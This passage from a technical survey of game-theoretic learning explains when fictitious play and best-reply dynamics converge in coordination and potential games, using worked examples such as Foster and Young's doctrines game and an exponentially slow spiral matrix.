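$$\Pr(\text{player 1 chooses A})=\frac{y}{x+y},\qquad \Pr(\text{player 2 chooses B})=\frac{x}{x+y}.$$

These are equal only if $x=y$, so two players with identical payoffs can miss each other forever only if both matches are worth the same. The couple who prefer different events can also miss each other forever, even though their payoffs differ, because in their mixed equilibrium each goes to their own favourite with the same probability, 2/3.

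In the exceptional games, players can fail to coordinate even if their payoffs and initial beliefs are rational numbers. The table above is a counterexample to Sela and Herreiner's claim that such players would coordinate, since 0.7, 0.3 and 1 are all rational.

A result that holds for "almost every game" may still leave out many games that arise in practice. Equal payoffs are exceptional if one draws payoffs at random, but they are common in real situations, such as the choice between the station and the library. Players can also take a long time to coordinate when payoffs are nearly equal. If the match on A pays 1.01 instead of 1, the players with opening beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3 first match in round 81. If it pays 1.001, they first match in round 801.

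### The continuous-time version

Many proofs about fictitious play use a version in which time is continuous. The discrete rule can be written as

$$f^{t+1}-f^{t}\in\frac{1}{t+1}\bigl(BR(f^{t})-f^{t}\bigr),$$

where $BR(f)$ is the set of combinations of best replies to $f$. If we treat $1/(t+1)$ as a short interval of time, this becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt}\in BR(x)-x.$$

This equation uses $\in$ because a player may have several best replies. Round $t$ of the game takes up only $1/t$ units of time in the equation, so a thousand rounds take about 7.5 units and a million take about 14.4.

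Mathematicians often call this equation "best-response dynamics", although it is a form of fictitious play. Under the best-reply dynamics of the earlier sections, a player jumps to the best reply to the last round, whereas here $x$ moves gradually towards the best reply, as an average does. Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017) mention both names in *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games*, and note that the equation can also describe a large population in which a small fraction of people revise their actions at any moment.

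Continuous time simplifies the convergence proof. The steps are infinitely small, so the error term disappears. $U$ then rises at a rate equal to the sum of the players' gains, and it can stop rising only at an equilibrium.

It is also easier to see what happens near a mixed equilibrium. Take the game that pays 1 for any match, and let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose A. Then

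$$U=xy+(1-x)(1-y).$$

At the mixed equilibrium, $x=y=1/2$ and $U=1/2$. If both players become equally more likely to choose A, $U$ rises. If one becomes more likely to choose A and the other equally less likely, $U$ falls. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle point of $U$. Swenson and Kar (2017), in *On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, note that mixed equilibria of potential games always lie at saddle points of the potential. In this game, beliefs can converge to the saddle point only along the line $x+y=1$. The beliefs in the table add up to 1 in every round, so they are on that line from the start.

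In the game with matches worth 2 and 1, the mixed equilibrium is at $x=y=1/3$. Suppose $x$ starts above 1/3 and $y$ below it. Player 1 then moves towards B and player 2 towards A, so the point $(x,y)$ moves in a straight line towards $(0,1)$. If $y$ reaches 1/3 first, player 1 reverses direction and both players move towards A. If $x$ reaches 1/3 first, player 2 reverses direction and both move towards B. They reach the mixed equilibrium only if $x$ and $y$ reach 1/3 at the same time, which requires $y=1-2x$ at the start. From $x=1/2$ and $y=0$, this takes $\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$ units of time. The equation does not determine what happens next, since the players can stay there for any length of time and then move towards either match.

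Swenson, Murray and Kar prove that in almost every game with identical payoffs, and in almost every potential game, the players converge to a pure equilibrium from almost every starting point. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume, as a line has zero area.

Swenson, Murray and Kar's proof first shows that any path converging to a mixed equilibrium reaches it in finite time. At distance $d$ from a nearby mixed equilibrium, the potential rises at a rate of at least a constant times $d$, but it differs from its equilibrium value by at most a constant times $d^2$. The remaining rise $v$ therefore shrinks at a rate of at least a constant times $\sqrt v$, so it reaches 0 in finite time. The proof then uses the fact that the equation cannot carry a region with positive volume into a region with zero volume in finite time. A single point has zero volume, so the starting points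 from which players reach it must also have zero volume. Almost every potential game has only finitely many equilibria, so the starting points that lead to any of the mixed ones have zero volume in total. For mixed equilibria in which only some of the actions have positive probability, the proof projects the paths into a smaller game.

### From continuous time back to rounds

Players who act in rounds follow the continuous paths more closely as their steps shrink. Swenson, Kar and colleagues (2016) use this in *Robustness Properties in Fictitious-Play-Type Algorithms* to show that the frequencies still approach equilibrium when players make errors in their best replies, as long as the errors go to zero. This is useful in large games, where exact best replies take a lot of computation. They also give a condition under which players can revise at different times.

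However, the result about pure equilibria does not carry over in the same form. In the game that pays 1 for any match, only starting points on the line $x+y=1$ lead to the mixed equilibrium in continuous time, but half of all opening beliefs lead to it in rounds, because the first steps are so large. If the opening beliefs count as much as $w$ observed rounds instead of one, the players never match from a fraction $1/(2w)$ of all opening beliefs, which is 5% for $w=10$ and 0.5% for $w=100$. As $w$ grows, the steps get smaller and these opening beliefs lie closer to the line.

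Players can also escape the mixed equilibrium by randomising a little. In smooth fictitious play, a player chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{U(a,f_{-i})}{\lambda}\right),$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ means that the player chooses the best reply more reliably. Swenson and Poor (2019), in *Smooth Fictitious Play in N × 2 Potential Games*, prove a result for potential games with any number of players and two actions each. In almost all of them, if $\lambda$ is small enough, the frequencies approach a point near a pure equilibrium with probability one, and this point gets closer to the equilibrium as $\lambda$ falls. This result is about play in rounds, and it doesn't exclude any starting points.

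It also applies to the game that pays 1 for any match. If $\lambda=0.2$, the players settle on one action, which each chooses about 99.3% of the time, and they match in about 98.6% of rounds. The occasional random choices push them off the line on which they would have failed to match forever. But when $\lambda$ is above 1/2, the players respond so weakly to their beliefs that each ends up choosing A half of the time, and they match only by chance.

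## Counterexamples when interests are close but not identical

Monderer and Shapley's theorem applies when players share a payoff or a potential. Players in a coordination game may share less, since both want to match but a mismatch can suit one of them better than the other. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle forever, using a game with no pure equilibrium. *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Foster and Young, 1996) presents two coordination games in which fictitious players can fail to match forever and their beliefs never settle. Convergence had seemed more likely in coordination games because best replies near a match lead to it, and some best replies near any mixed equilibrium lead away from it.

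### The doctrines game

Two groups of academics, Row and Column, each announce a position in every round. They choose among three doctrines, A, B and C, and each doctrine has two versions, such as A′ and A″. A group's payoff depends on how its position compares with the other group's:

| The group's position | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Same doctrine and same version as the other group | 24 |
| Same doctrine, different version | 6 |
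| The next doctrine, in either version | 18 |
| The doctrine before, in either version | 0 |

B comes next after A, C after B, and A after C. Both groups get 24 when they agree and 6 when they dispute the version. Their interests conflict only when they choose different doctrines, because then one gets 18 and the other 0. There is also a fourth doctrine, D, which they use only in the first two rounds. Those rounds give Row a slight preference for the ′ versions and Column a slight preference for the ″ versions. Play then continues as follows:

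| Rounds | Row | Column | Length of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | A′, A″ | A″, A′ | 2 |
| 5–18 | B′, B″, B′, … | B″, B′, B″, … | 14 |
| 19–92 | C′, C″, C′, … | C″, C′, C″, … | 74 |
| 93–466 | A′, A″, A′, … | A″, A′, A″, … | 374 |

During a dispute over a doctrine, each group copies the version the other has just announced, so they keep swapping versions, like the players with two equally good meeting places. Unlike those players, they are also drawn to another option, a different doctrine. In a dispute over A, each group alternates between A′ and A″, so either version of A would earn the other group an average of $(24+6)/2=15$ per round, while B would earn it 18. Eventually B looks better overall, and both groups move to B in the same round. They choose different versions again, so each gets 6 instead of the 18 it expected.

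To work out how long the disputes last, we score each position by the total it would have earned against all of the other group's past announcements. A fictitious player picks the position with the highest score. Let $t_k$ be the length of dispute $k$, and suppose that disputes $k$, $k+1$ and $k+2$ are over B, C and A.

- When the dispute over B starts, A and B have almost equal scores.
- During that dispute, B's score rises by 15 per round and A's doesn't change.
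- During the dispute over C, A's score rises by 18 per round and B's doesn't change.
- During the dispute over A, B catches up by 3 per round.

A is therefore ahead by about $18t_{k+1}-15t_k$ when the dispute over A starts, and B needs a third as many rounds to catch up:

$$t_{k+2}=6t_{k+1}-5t_k.$$

Foster and Young show that this is exact after accounting for rounding. Starting from 2 and 14, it gives 74, 374 and 1,874, and in general $t_k=3\cdot5^{k-1}-1$.

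Each dispute is about five times as long as the last, so when it ends it makes up about four-fifths of all rounds. When a late dispute over A ends, the groups have spent about 81% of their rounds on A, 16% on C and 3% on B. When the next one ends, the shares are 81% for B, 16% for A and 3% for C. The frequencies therefore never settle, and they never get close to an equilibrium that mixes all three doctrines, which would need equal shares. If every dispute had the same length, each new one would change the averages less than the one before, and the frequencies would settle.

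After the opening, the groups never choose different doctrines, so neither receives the 18 or the 0. Those payoffs affect only what the groups expect. If the 18 were 0, the groups would have identical payoffs, leaving D aside. They could still dispute the two versions of A forever, but their beliefs would approach an equilibrium, by Monderer and Shapley's theorem.

### Best reply succeeds where fictitious play fails

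The doctrines game has no ordinal potential, so it doesn't contradict the convergence theorems. Suppose Row is on A′ and Column is on A″. Row can raise its payoff from 6 to 18 by moving to B′, which leaves Column with 0. Column can then get 6 by moving to B″. Two more switches of this kind take them to C′ and C″, and another two take them back to A′ and A″. Each switch benefits the group that makes it, so an ordinal potential would have to rise at all six switches and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

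However, none of the switches to a new doctrine is a best reply to the other group's current position. Row's best reply to A″ is A″, which gives a payoff of 24. In any two-player coordination game, the best reply to an action is its match, so if players best-reply one at a time, mismatched players reach a match in one move. Foster and Young (1995), in an earlier version of their paper, describe this as a graph in which every best reply leads to a match and none leads away from one. The doctrines game shows that fictitious play can fail to converge even when best replies can't cycle.

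The players coordinate because they take turns. If they chose best replies simultaneously, they would still swap actions. They also match under Brown's alternating version of fictitious play if they have no earlier history.

The failure in the doctrines game is fragile. The groups' counts of the two versions are always nearly tied, so a single accidental match is enough to break the pattern. For example, suppose Row mistakenly announces A″ instead of A′ in a round when Column announces A″. Both have now seen A″ once more than A′, so both choose A″ in the next round, and each further match strengthens that choice. A slight change in the payoffs can also end the disputes. Foster and Young called such examples "knife-edge in construction" in 1995, and the 1996 version adds a second game to show that fictitious play can fail more robustly.

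### The merry-go-round game

Rick and Cathy are in love but not allowed to communicate. Once a day, each chooses a pair of horses on a merry-go-round, and they would most like to ride side by side. Otherwise, each wants to see the other without turning around too far. All the horses face the same way, so a rider can easily see somebody a little ahead but not somebody a little behind. With seven pairs of horses, the payoffs are:

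| Places by which the other rider is ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Cathy is four places ahead of Rick on a circle of seven places, so he is three places ahead of her. He gets 4 and she gets 5. If he moves forward one place, he gets 5 and she gets 4. She can then do the same, and so on round the circle. Foster and Young prove that this chase can continue forever under fictitious play if the number of places is odd and at least seven.

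The stages between moves get longer because each rider responds to the other's average position. Rick moves only after Cathy has spent enough rounds in her new place to outweigh the earlier rounds, which are more numerous each time. In Foster and Young's example, which adds two actions to start the chase, the first stages last 8, 14, 23 and 54 rounds, and the twentieth lasts 99,719. The stages more than double in length every two moves, so the frequencies never converge.

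At the end of the twentieth stage, Rick has spent about 61% of all rounds in his current place. Cathy still doesn't join him, because against his past choices she would average about 3.9 in his place and about 4.6 in her own. In his place she would get 6 for each round he spent there, but nothing for the rounds he spent in his previous two places, which make up another third of the total. The riders therefore keep getting 4 or 5 each instead of 6, a much smaller loss than in the doctrines game.

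Foster and Young suggest that two scientific societies could get into a similar chase when choosing dates for their annual meetings. They would get the most publicity by meeting on the same day. If they meet on different days, the earlier meeting takes attention from the later one. The order of dates is circular, because December comes before the next January, and the number of dates, 365, is odd.

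A single accidental match would hardly affect this chase once it is well under way, because it would be one round among hundreds of thousands. The chase also doesn't depend on both players switching at once, since Rick and Cathy always move in different rounds. Each move raises the mover's payoff from 4 to 5, and fourteen moves bring both players back to where they started, so this game has no ordinal potential either. Foster and Young conjecture that even repeated random mistakes would not end the chase if the players remembered every round equally, and that players need both mistakes and limited memory to be sure of coordinating in every coordination game.

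### Payoffs that are nearly shared

Neither game is close to having a potential. In a potential game, the gains from single switches add up to zero around any loop. The gains from the six switches in the doctrines game total 54, so any potential game must differ from it by at least 9 in one or more of those gains, which is large compared with the payoff of 24 for a match. These examples leave open whether a much smaller departure from shared payoffs would also break the guarantee.

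A small change in payoffs can determine whether fictitious play converges. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* gives an example with three actions, in which both players get $v$ if they match, and otherwise one gets 1 and the other 0. If $v$ is slightly above 1, fictitious players who start with any pair of actions end up repeating a match. If $v$ is slightly below 1 and they start on the same action, they keep switching to another action together, and the frequencies cycle forever. The players still coordinate even though play does not converge, since they match in every round and get almost 1 each, whereas the only equilibrium gives them about 2/3.

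Such a sudden change can't happen close to a potential game. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo measure the distance $\delta$ between two games by the largest difference in what a player would gain from the same switch. Potential games satisfy a set of linear equations, so a computer can reliably find the nearest one by convex optimisation. Candogan and colleagues state their results in terms of $\varepsilon$-equilibria, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching alone.

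When players revise one at a time in random order, each choosing a best reply, play eventually stays among the $\delta h$-equilibria, where $h$ is the number of action combinations. If the players never settle, they keep returning to the same combinations, so their switches form loops. The gains around a loop would add up to zero in the potential game, and each gain in the actual game is at most $\delta$ larger than its counterpart there. A loop that repeats no combination has at most $h$ switches, so its gains add up to at most $\delta h$. No switch in the loop lowers the payoff of the player making it, so no single gain can exceed this total.

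This bound is weak in large games. With ten players and ten actions each, even $\delta=0.000001$ gives $\delta h=10{,}000$. *Asymmetric Network Games* (Rokade, Jain and colleagues, 2025) avoids the factor $h$ by having players ignore any gain of $\delta+\varepsilon$ or less. Every switch then raises the potential by more than $\varepsilon$, so the players stop after finitely many switches, at a $(\delta+\varepsilon)$-equilibrium. The paper studies network games with continuous actions, but this argument also works for finite games. The paper also shows that in one standard class of network games, $\delta$ is proportional to how unequally the players influence one another.

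For fictitious play with $n$ players, Candogan and colleagues prove that the frequencies approach the set of mixed strategies whose potential is at least the lowest potential of any $n\delta$-equilibrium. This set can be large if the game has several equilibria, because it includes everything with a higher potential than the worst of them. A second theorem gives a smaller region for games with finitely many equilibria. If $\delta$ is small enough, the frequencies end up within a distance

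$$\frac{4nL\,f(n\delta)}{\varepsilon}+f(n\delta+\varepsilon)$$

of an equilibrium, for any sufficiently small $\varepsilon>0$. Here $f(a)$ is the greatest distance from any $a$-equilibrium to the nearest exact equilibrium, and $L$ limits how fast the potential can change. The region shrinks to the equilibrium as $\delta$ goes to 0, but how small $\delta$ must be depends on the game's payoffs. The bound for best reply depends only on $\delta$ and $h$.

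Candogan and colleagues compare the bounds in a game between two colleagues who can work, shirk at the office or shirk at home:

| | Work | Office | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | 90, 90 | −12, −12 | 48, 48 |
| **Office** | −12, −12 | 1, −1 | 24, 24 |
| **Home** | 48, 48 | 24, 24 | 1, −1 |

The colleagues have different payoffs only when they shirk in the same place. Changing those payoffs to 0 gives an identical-interest game at distance $\delta=1$. There are nine combinations, so one-at-a-time best reply must end at a 9-equilibrium. The only 9-equilibrium is for both to work, which is also the exact equilibrium. For fictitious play, the first theorem guarantees only that each colleague's frequency of working approaches at least 0.88. But working is the best reply to such frequencies, so from then on both colleagues work in every round and the frequencies go to 1.

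These theorems imply little about games at a moderate distance from a potential game. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) scores games from 0 to 1 by how much of the players' gains from switching actions can be explained by a potential. A potential game scores 1, a version of the couple's game 0.94 and Shapley's game 0.36. In randomly drawn games, learning rarely converged when the score was below 0.4 and mostly converged when it was above 0.6. This is only indirect evidence about fictitious play, because the simulated players used another rule, online mirror descent, which gradually shifts probability towards actions with higher payoffs. Simulations with correlated payoffs, discussed later, test best reply and fictitious play directly.

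## How long each rule can take in the worst case

Players who share a payoff reach an equilibrium if they best-reply one at a time, and their beliefs approach an equilibrium under fictitious play, but fictitious play can take far longer. In a two-player game with $n$ actions each, players who take turns best-replying stop after at most $2n-1$ moves. Fictitious play can take more than a hundred billion rounds in a game with eight actions each.

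### Two players who take turns finish quickly

Suppose player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column in an $n\times n$ table of shared payoffs, and a player who is already best-replying doesn't switch. When player 1 best-replies, play moves to the highest payoff in the current column. If player 2 then switches columns, the payoff rises above every payoff in the column player 2 left. The payoff never falls, so play can't return to that column.

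If player 1 moves first, each of player 2's moves therefore leads to a new column, so player 2 makes at most $n-1$ moves. The players alternate, because a player who has just best-replied has nothing to gain by moving again until the other switches. So player 1 makes at most $n$ moves, and the total is at most $2n-1$. If player 2 moves first, the same argument works with rows and columns exchanged. It also works in any two-player potential game, with the potential in place of the shared payoff.

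This game with two actions each reaches the limit:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 3 |
| **B** | 1 | 2 |

From (A,A), player 1 moves to B, player 2 moves to B, and player 1 moves back to A, which makes three moves.

The proof depends on players choosing the best reply, not just any improvement. Suppose the payoffs increase from 1 to $n^2$ along a path that goes right along the top row, left along the second row, and so on. Players who take the smallest improvement available, and who sometimes get several turns in a row, may visit every combination of actions. With ten actions each, that takes 99 moves, while best replies take at most 19.

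### With many players, best reply can take exponentially long

If $n$ players have two actions each, there are $2^n$ combinations of actions, and players may have to pass through a large share of them. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, construct a game in which this happens. They treat each combination as a corner of an $n$-dimensional cube, so one player's switch is a step along an edge. They then take a snake, which is a path along the edges that never comes within one step of a corner it has already visited, except the one it has just left.

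All players receive 1 at the start of the snake, 2 at the next corner, 3 at the one after, and so on, and 0 everywhere off the snake. At every corner before the end, only one player can gain by switching, and that switch leads to the next corner, so play passes through every remaining corner whatever the order of turns. With three players, one snake is 000, 001, 011, 111, 110, which takes four moves. With $n$ players, some snakes are at least a fixed fraction of $2^n$ moves long.

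A computer could find the best combination in this game by searching the whole payoff table, which takes about as many steps. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, therefore consider games that have a short description but a payoff table far too long to write out. They prove that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete for congestion games, which are all potential games. In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the delay on each resource depends on how many players use it.

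PLS, or "polynomial local search", is a class of problems in which a computer tries to find a solution that no small change improves. The computer must be able to quickly produce a first solution, score it, and find a better neighbouring solution if there is one. Each step is fast, but the number of steps may be exponential. In a congestion game, the solutions are combinations of actions, and two combinations are neighbours if they differ in one player's action. A problem in the class is PLS-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all the others. Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, emphasises that PLS-completeness is a statement about all possible methods, and that the task is to find any local optimum, even a poor one.

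The simplest construction by Fabrikant and colleagues amounts to a game of choosing teams. Each player joins one of two teams, and certain groups of three have a weight. If all three members of a group join the same team, each of them receives a penalty equal to the group's weight. When a player changes teams, that player's total penalty changes by the same amount as the combined weight of all groups whose members are on the same team. If every player's penalty were this combined weight instead, each player's gain from switching would stay the same, but all players would have identical payoffs. So finding a pure equilibrium is just as hard in identical-interest games. The weights may have many digits, which allows the combined weight to fall by small amounts a very large number of times.

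PLS-completeness does not rule out a fast method of finding an equilibrium, but Fabrikant and colleagues showed that best-reply dynamics can be slow whether or not one exists. In some congestion games, there are starting combinations from which every sequence of improving switches to an equilibrium is exponentially long, whatever order the players move in. According to *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011), this is true of almost all starting combinations in the hard games.

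Best-reply dynamics is still fast in some large classes of games. *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020) cites a proof that every sequence of best replies is short if each player's options have a structure called a matroid. This includes games in which each player uses one resource, such as one of several parallel roads. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) argues that the hard cases are "fragile", because small random changes to the costs make approximate equilibria easy to find.

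### The spiral matrix

For fictitious play, two players are enough to cause a very long delay. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* presents an identical-interest game whose payoffs rise by 1 at each step along a spiral. The spiral starts in the bottom left corner, goes up to the top row, right to the last column, down to the second-last row, left to the second column, and continues inwards in the same way. All other payoffs are 0. With four actions each, the table is:

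| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **Row 4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is at row 2 and column 3, where both players get 7. Starting from row 4 and column 1, players who best-reply one at a time reach it in six moves, and their payoffs after each move are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Simultaneous best reply takes the same six steps, because only one player wants to switch at a time.

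Players using fictitious play follow the same path but stay longer and longer at each point. Suppose an indifferent player keeps the current action. As in the doctrines game, an action's score is the total it would have earned against the other player's past actions. The last column of this table shows how far the current action's score is ahead of the score of the next action on the spiral when a stage begins.

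| Rounds | Row, column | Payoff | Length of stage | Lead to overcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2–3 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4–10 | 1, 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 11–38 | 3, 4 | 4 | 28 | 27 |
| 39–179 | 3, 2 | 5 | 141 | 140 |
| 180–1025 | 2, 2 | 6 | 846 | 845 |
| From 1026 | 2, 3 | 7 | Forever | |

In round 180, the row player has just moved to row 2. The column player could now get 7 from column 3 instead of 6 from column 2. But the row player spent 169 earlier rounds on row 3, where column 2 earns 5 and column 3 earns nothing. Column 2 therefore has a lead of $169\times5=845$. Column 3 catches up by one point per round, so the column player stays on column 2 for 846 rounds.

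During those rounds, row 2 and column 2 build up scores of their own, and in a larger spiral these would delay the later switches even more. Let $T_k$ be the number of rounds for which the players get $k$. The player who has to switch next is using an action that would have earned $k-1$ in every round of the last two stages, while the next action on the spiral would have earned nothing so far. The next action then gains one point per round. So

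$$T_k=(k-1)(T_{k-1}+T_{k-2})+1,$$

with $T_0=0$ and $T_1=1$. This gives the following waiting times for larger spirals:

| Actions each | Moves under best reply | First round in which fictitious players play the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1,026 |
| 6 | 10 | 4,745,360 |
| 8 | 14 | About 110 billion |

Panageas and colleagues prove that, for even $n$, the number of rounds is at least of order

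$$4^n\left(\left(\tfrac n2-2\right)!\right)^4.$$

This holds for any tie-breaking rule. In the paper's run of the four-action game, which breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered action, the players first reach the equilibrium in round 990 instead of 1,026. The formula is also conservative. For $n=8$ it gives about a million rounds, and the actual wait is roughly a hundred thousand times longer.

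Players who start on a random combination may begin further along the spiral. If they start at the payoff of 6, they get 7 in the next round, because no scores from earlier rounds delay the switch. But they start in the bottom left corner with probability $1/n^2$, so the average wait is still at least $1/n^2$ times the wait from that corner. Taking turns wouldn't help either, because the players in this game never switch at the same time.

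### What the delay costs

The players earn a fairly good payoff before they reach the equilibrium. In the first 1,025 rounds of the game with four actions, they average about 5.8, compared with 7 at the equilibrium. In the game with eight actions, they earn 14 for most of the delay, and the best payoff is 15. For someone who only wants a good payoff, the delay is much less serious than it would seem from the number of rounds.

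With different payoffs, however, the delay can keep the players far below the best payoff for a long time. Suppose each payoff on the spiral is 1.5 times the previous one. The same calculation gives stages that roughly double in length, so the total wait is still exponential in the number of actions. Ten steps before the end, the players are still getting less than 2% of the best payoff. Reaching that point takes about a thousandth of the total wait, but even that is a very long time if the spiral is large.

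Settling for an approximate equilibrium doesn't help the players either, unless they accept a poor result. Every switch in the original spiral raises the payoff by exactly 1, so players who ignored gains of 1 or less would never leave the corner, where they get 1. The bound by Panageas and colleagues also covers approximate equilibria, but their proof requires the remaining gains to be at most $1/(56n^3)^2$.

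### Why the continuous-time version looks fast

Swenson and Kar prove that continuous-time fictitious play converges exponentially in almost every potential game, from almost every starting point. The distance to equilibrium at time $s$ is at most $c\,e^{-s}$, where $c$ depends on the game and the starting point. The result applies to the spiral game because its only equilibrium is strict.

The result is compatible with the long delay for two reasons. First, round $T$ corresponds to a continuous time $s$ of about $\ln T$, so $e^{-s}$ is only about $1/T$. Second, the exponential decline starts only when the players' averages are close enough to a pure equilibrium for that equilibrium to be the unique best reply. If that happens at time $\tau$, the proof gives a constant $c$ proportional to $e^{\tau}$, which is roughly the number of rounds played by then.

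In the run with four actions, the players were away from the equilibrium in a share $1025/T$ of the first $T$ rounds, once $T$ exceeds 1,025. This is the same kind of bound, with the whole delay in the numerator, and it falls to 1% only in round 102,500.

Solving the continuous equation from the same corner gives similar results. The players start moving towards the equilibrium actions after 6.3 units of time with four actions each, 14.8 units with six, and 24.8 units with eight. The corresponding values of $e^\tau$ are 552, about 2.6 million and about 59 billion. These are somewhat lower than the waits in rounds because players in continuous time switch exactly when two scores are equal.

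### Fictitious play with many players

Fictitious players face the same delays on a snake as on the spiral, but the path can be far longer. Anagnostides and colleagues consider players who best-reply to the combinations of actions that the others have played together. With two players, this is the same as best-replying to the empirical frequencies. In the game with three players and payoffs from 1 to 5, best reply takes four moves, while fictitious players first reach the end in round 32 if indifferent players do not switch.

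With three or more players, the recursion is more complicated because a player may have to switch back to an action used earlier, as the third player does in this example. That action already has some credit, which shortens the wait, but Anagnostides and colleagues show that the stage with payoff $k$ still lasts at least $(k-1)!$ rounds. A snake with 20 combinations therefore takes at least $18!$ rounds, or about 6.4 quadrillion.

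The longest snakes have length proportional to $2^n$, so the wait is at least $(C\,2^n)!$ rounds for some positive constant $C$. This is doubly exponential in the number of players, whereas best reply needs a number of moves proportional to $2^n$ on the same path. If the payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound also applies to approximate equilibria in which players could gain up to about $1/2^n$ by switching strategies.

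### Forgetting removes the delay

The spiral is slow because old rounds never lose weight. Suppose the players use the recall weights from the first section, so that a round of age $s$ counts $g^s$. After $m$ rounds on a new action, everything that happened earlier makes up at most a share $g^m$ of the other player's belief. In the stage with payoff $k$, the next action is better as soon as $1-g^m>(k-1)g^m$, which simplifies to

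$$g^m<\frac1k.$$

With $g=0.9$, the stage with payoff 6 lasts at most 18 rounds instead of 846. In the game with eight actions, the players reach the equilibrium in at most about 250 rounds instead of 110 billion. But short memory can also prevent coordination. In the game with matches worth 2 and 1, players with $g$ below 1/2 could keep mismatching forever.

A similar contrast appears between two versions of regret matching, a learning rule that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. A player's regret for an action is the total payoff that action would have earned so far, minus the total the player actually earned. When at least one regret is positive, regret matching chooses among the actions with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret. Regret matching+ does the same but resets negative regrets to zero after every round.

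*Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) proves that this small change can make an exponential difference. On a version of the spiral with $m$ actions per player, regret matching needs $m^{\Omega(m)}$ rounds to reach even an approximate equilibrium, whether the players update in turn or simultaneously. Here $\Omega(m)$ means at least a constant times $m$. With regret matching+, players who update in turn get within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium in a number of rounds that grows no faster than $1/\varepsilon^4$.

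The run in the table shows why. By the end of round 179, the players have earned 843 points, and column 3 would have earned none, so its regret is −843 and rises by 1 per round from then on. Under regret matching, the column player would wait more than 800 rounds before trying column 3. Under regret matching+, the regret would be 0 at the start of round 180 and positive one round later.

Regret matching guarantees that a player's average regret soon becomes small. But on the spiral, it is small long before the players are near an equilibrium, because an action can do badly on average against the whole history and still be the best reply to what the other player is doing now.

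Rules that add some randomness to the choice of actions can still be slow. Anagnostides and colleagues study follow the regularized leader, a family of rules in which players maximise their total past payoff minus a penalty for putting too much probability on a few actions. Fictitious play is the limiting case without a penalty. Another well-known member is multiplicative weights, which plays each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\eta_t\times\text{score})$. When each player has $m$ actions, these rules can take $2^{\Omega(m\log m)}$ rounds on a version of the spiral, whether $\eta_t$ is constant or falls like $1/t^\alpha$ with $\alpha<1$. Smooth fictitious play, described earlier, uses average instead of total payoffs, which corresponds to $\alpha=1$, so it falls just outside this result.

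Anagnostides and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the delay. If players in a potential game update in turn, use any rule whose average regret goes to zero, and change their strategy only when they gain at least $\varepsilon$, they get close to an equilibrium within $\exp(O(1/\varepsilon^2))$ rounds. Each change raises the potential by at least $\varepsilon$, which limits the number of changes, and each wait between changes is at most a certain multiple of the time already passed. The length of each stage on the spiral also depends on how long the players have already been playing.

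### Slow convergence in zero-sum games

Much of the research on the speed of fictitious play concerns zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The frequencies approach equilibrium in these games too, and researchers measure the remaining gap by adding up what the two players could still gain by switching. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that this gap shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$ after $t$ rounds. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan found a counterexample in 2014, but it relied on a tie-breaking rule designed to slow the players down.

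Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructs a game in which each player has ten actions and the gap shrinks at a rate of only $t^{-1/3}$, even though no ties occur after the first round. The game combines three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the players move from one copy to the next in a way that undoes much of their progress. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extend this to a rate of $t^{-1/k}$ for every whole number $k\ge2$, using games with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player. Leaving constants aside, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes ten thousand rounds at Karlin's rate, a million at Wang's, and $10^{16}$ at the rate for $k=8$, which requires 76 actions per player.

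On the spiral, players with a shared payoff take a very long time to find the equilibrium, but then they repeat it in every round and their distance from it falls like $1/t$. In these zero-sum games, the players keep cycling through their actions, and the slow rate continues forever.

In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) propose a faster variant of fictitious play for zero-sum games. It replaces the usual step size of $1/(t+1)$ with whichever step leaves the smallest gap, subject to a small minimum. They prove that the gap then falls like $1/t$, multiplied by a constant that depends on the game. Players on the spiral need to discard much of the past, and a large step does this, but the proof does not cover games with shared payoffs.

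Markakis and Santorinaios also mention anticipatory fictitious play, in which each player adds the other's predicted next action to the history before best-replying. This would help very little on the spiral, because one extra observation hardly affects a lead of 845 points.

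## How mistakes and limited memory decide which equilibrium is reached

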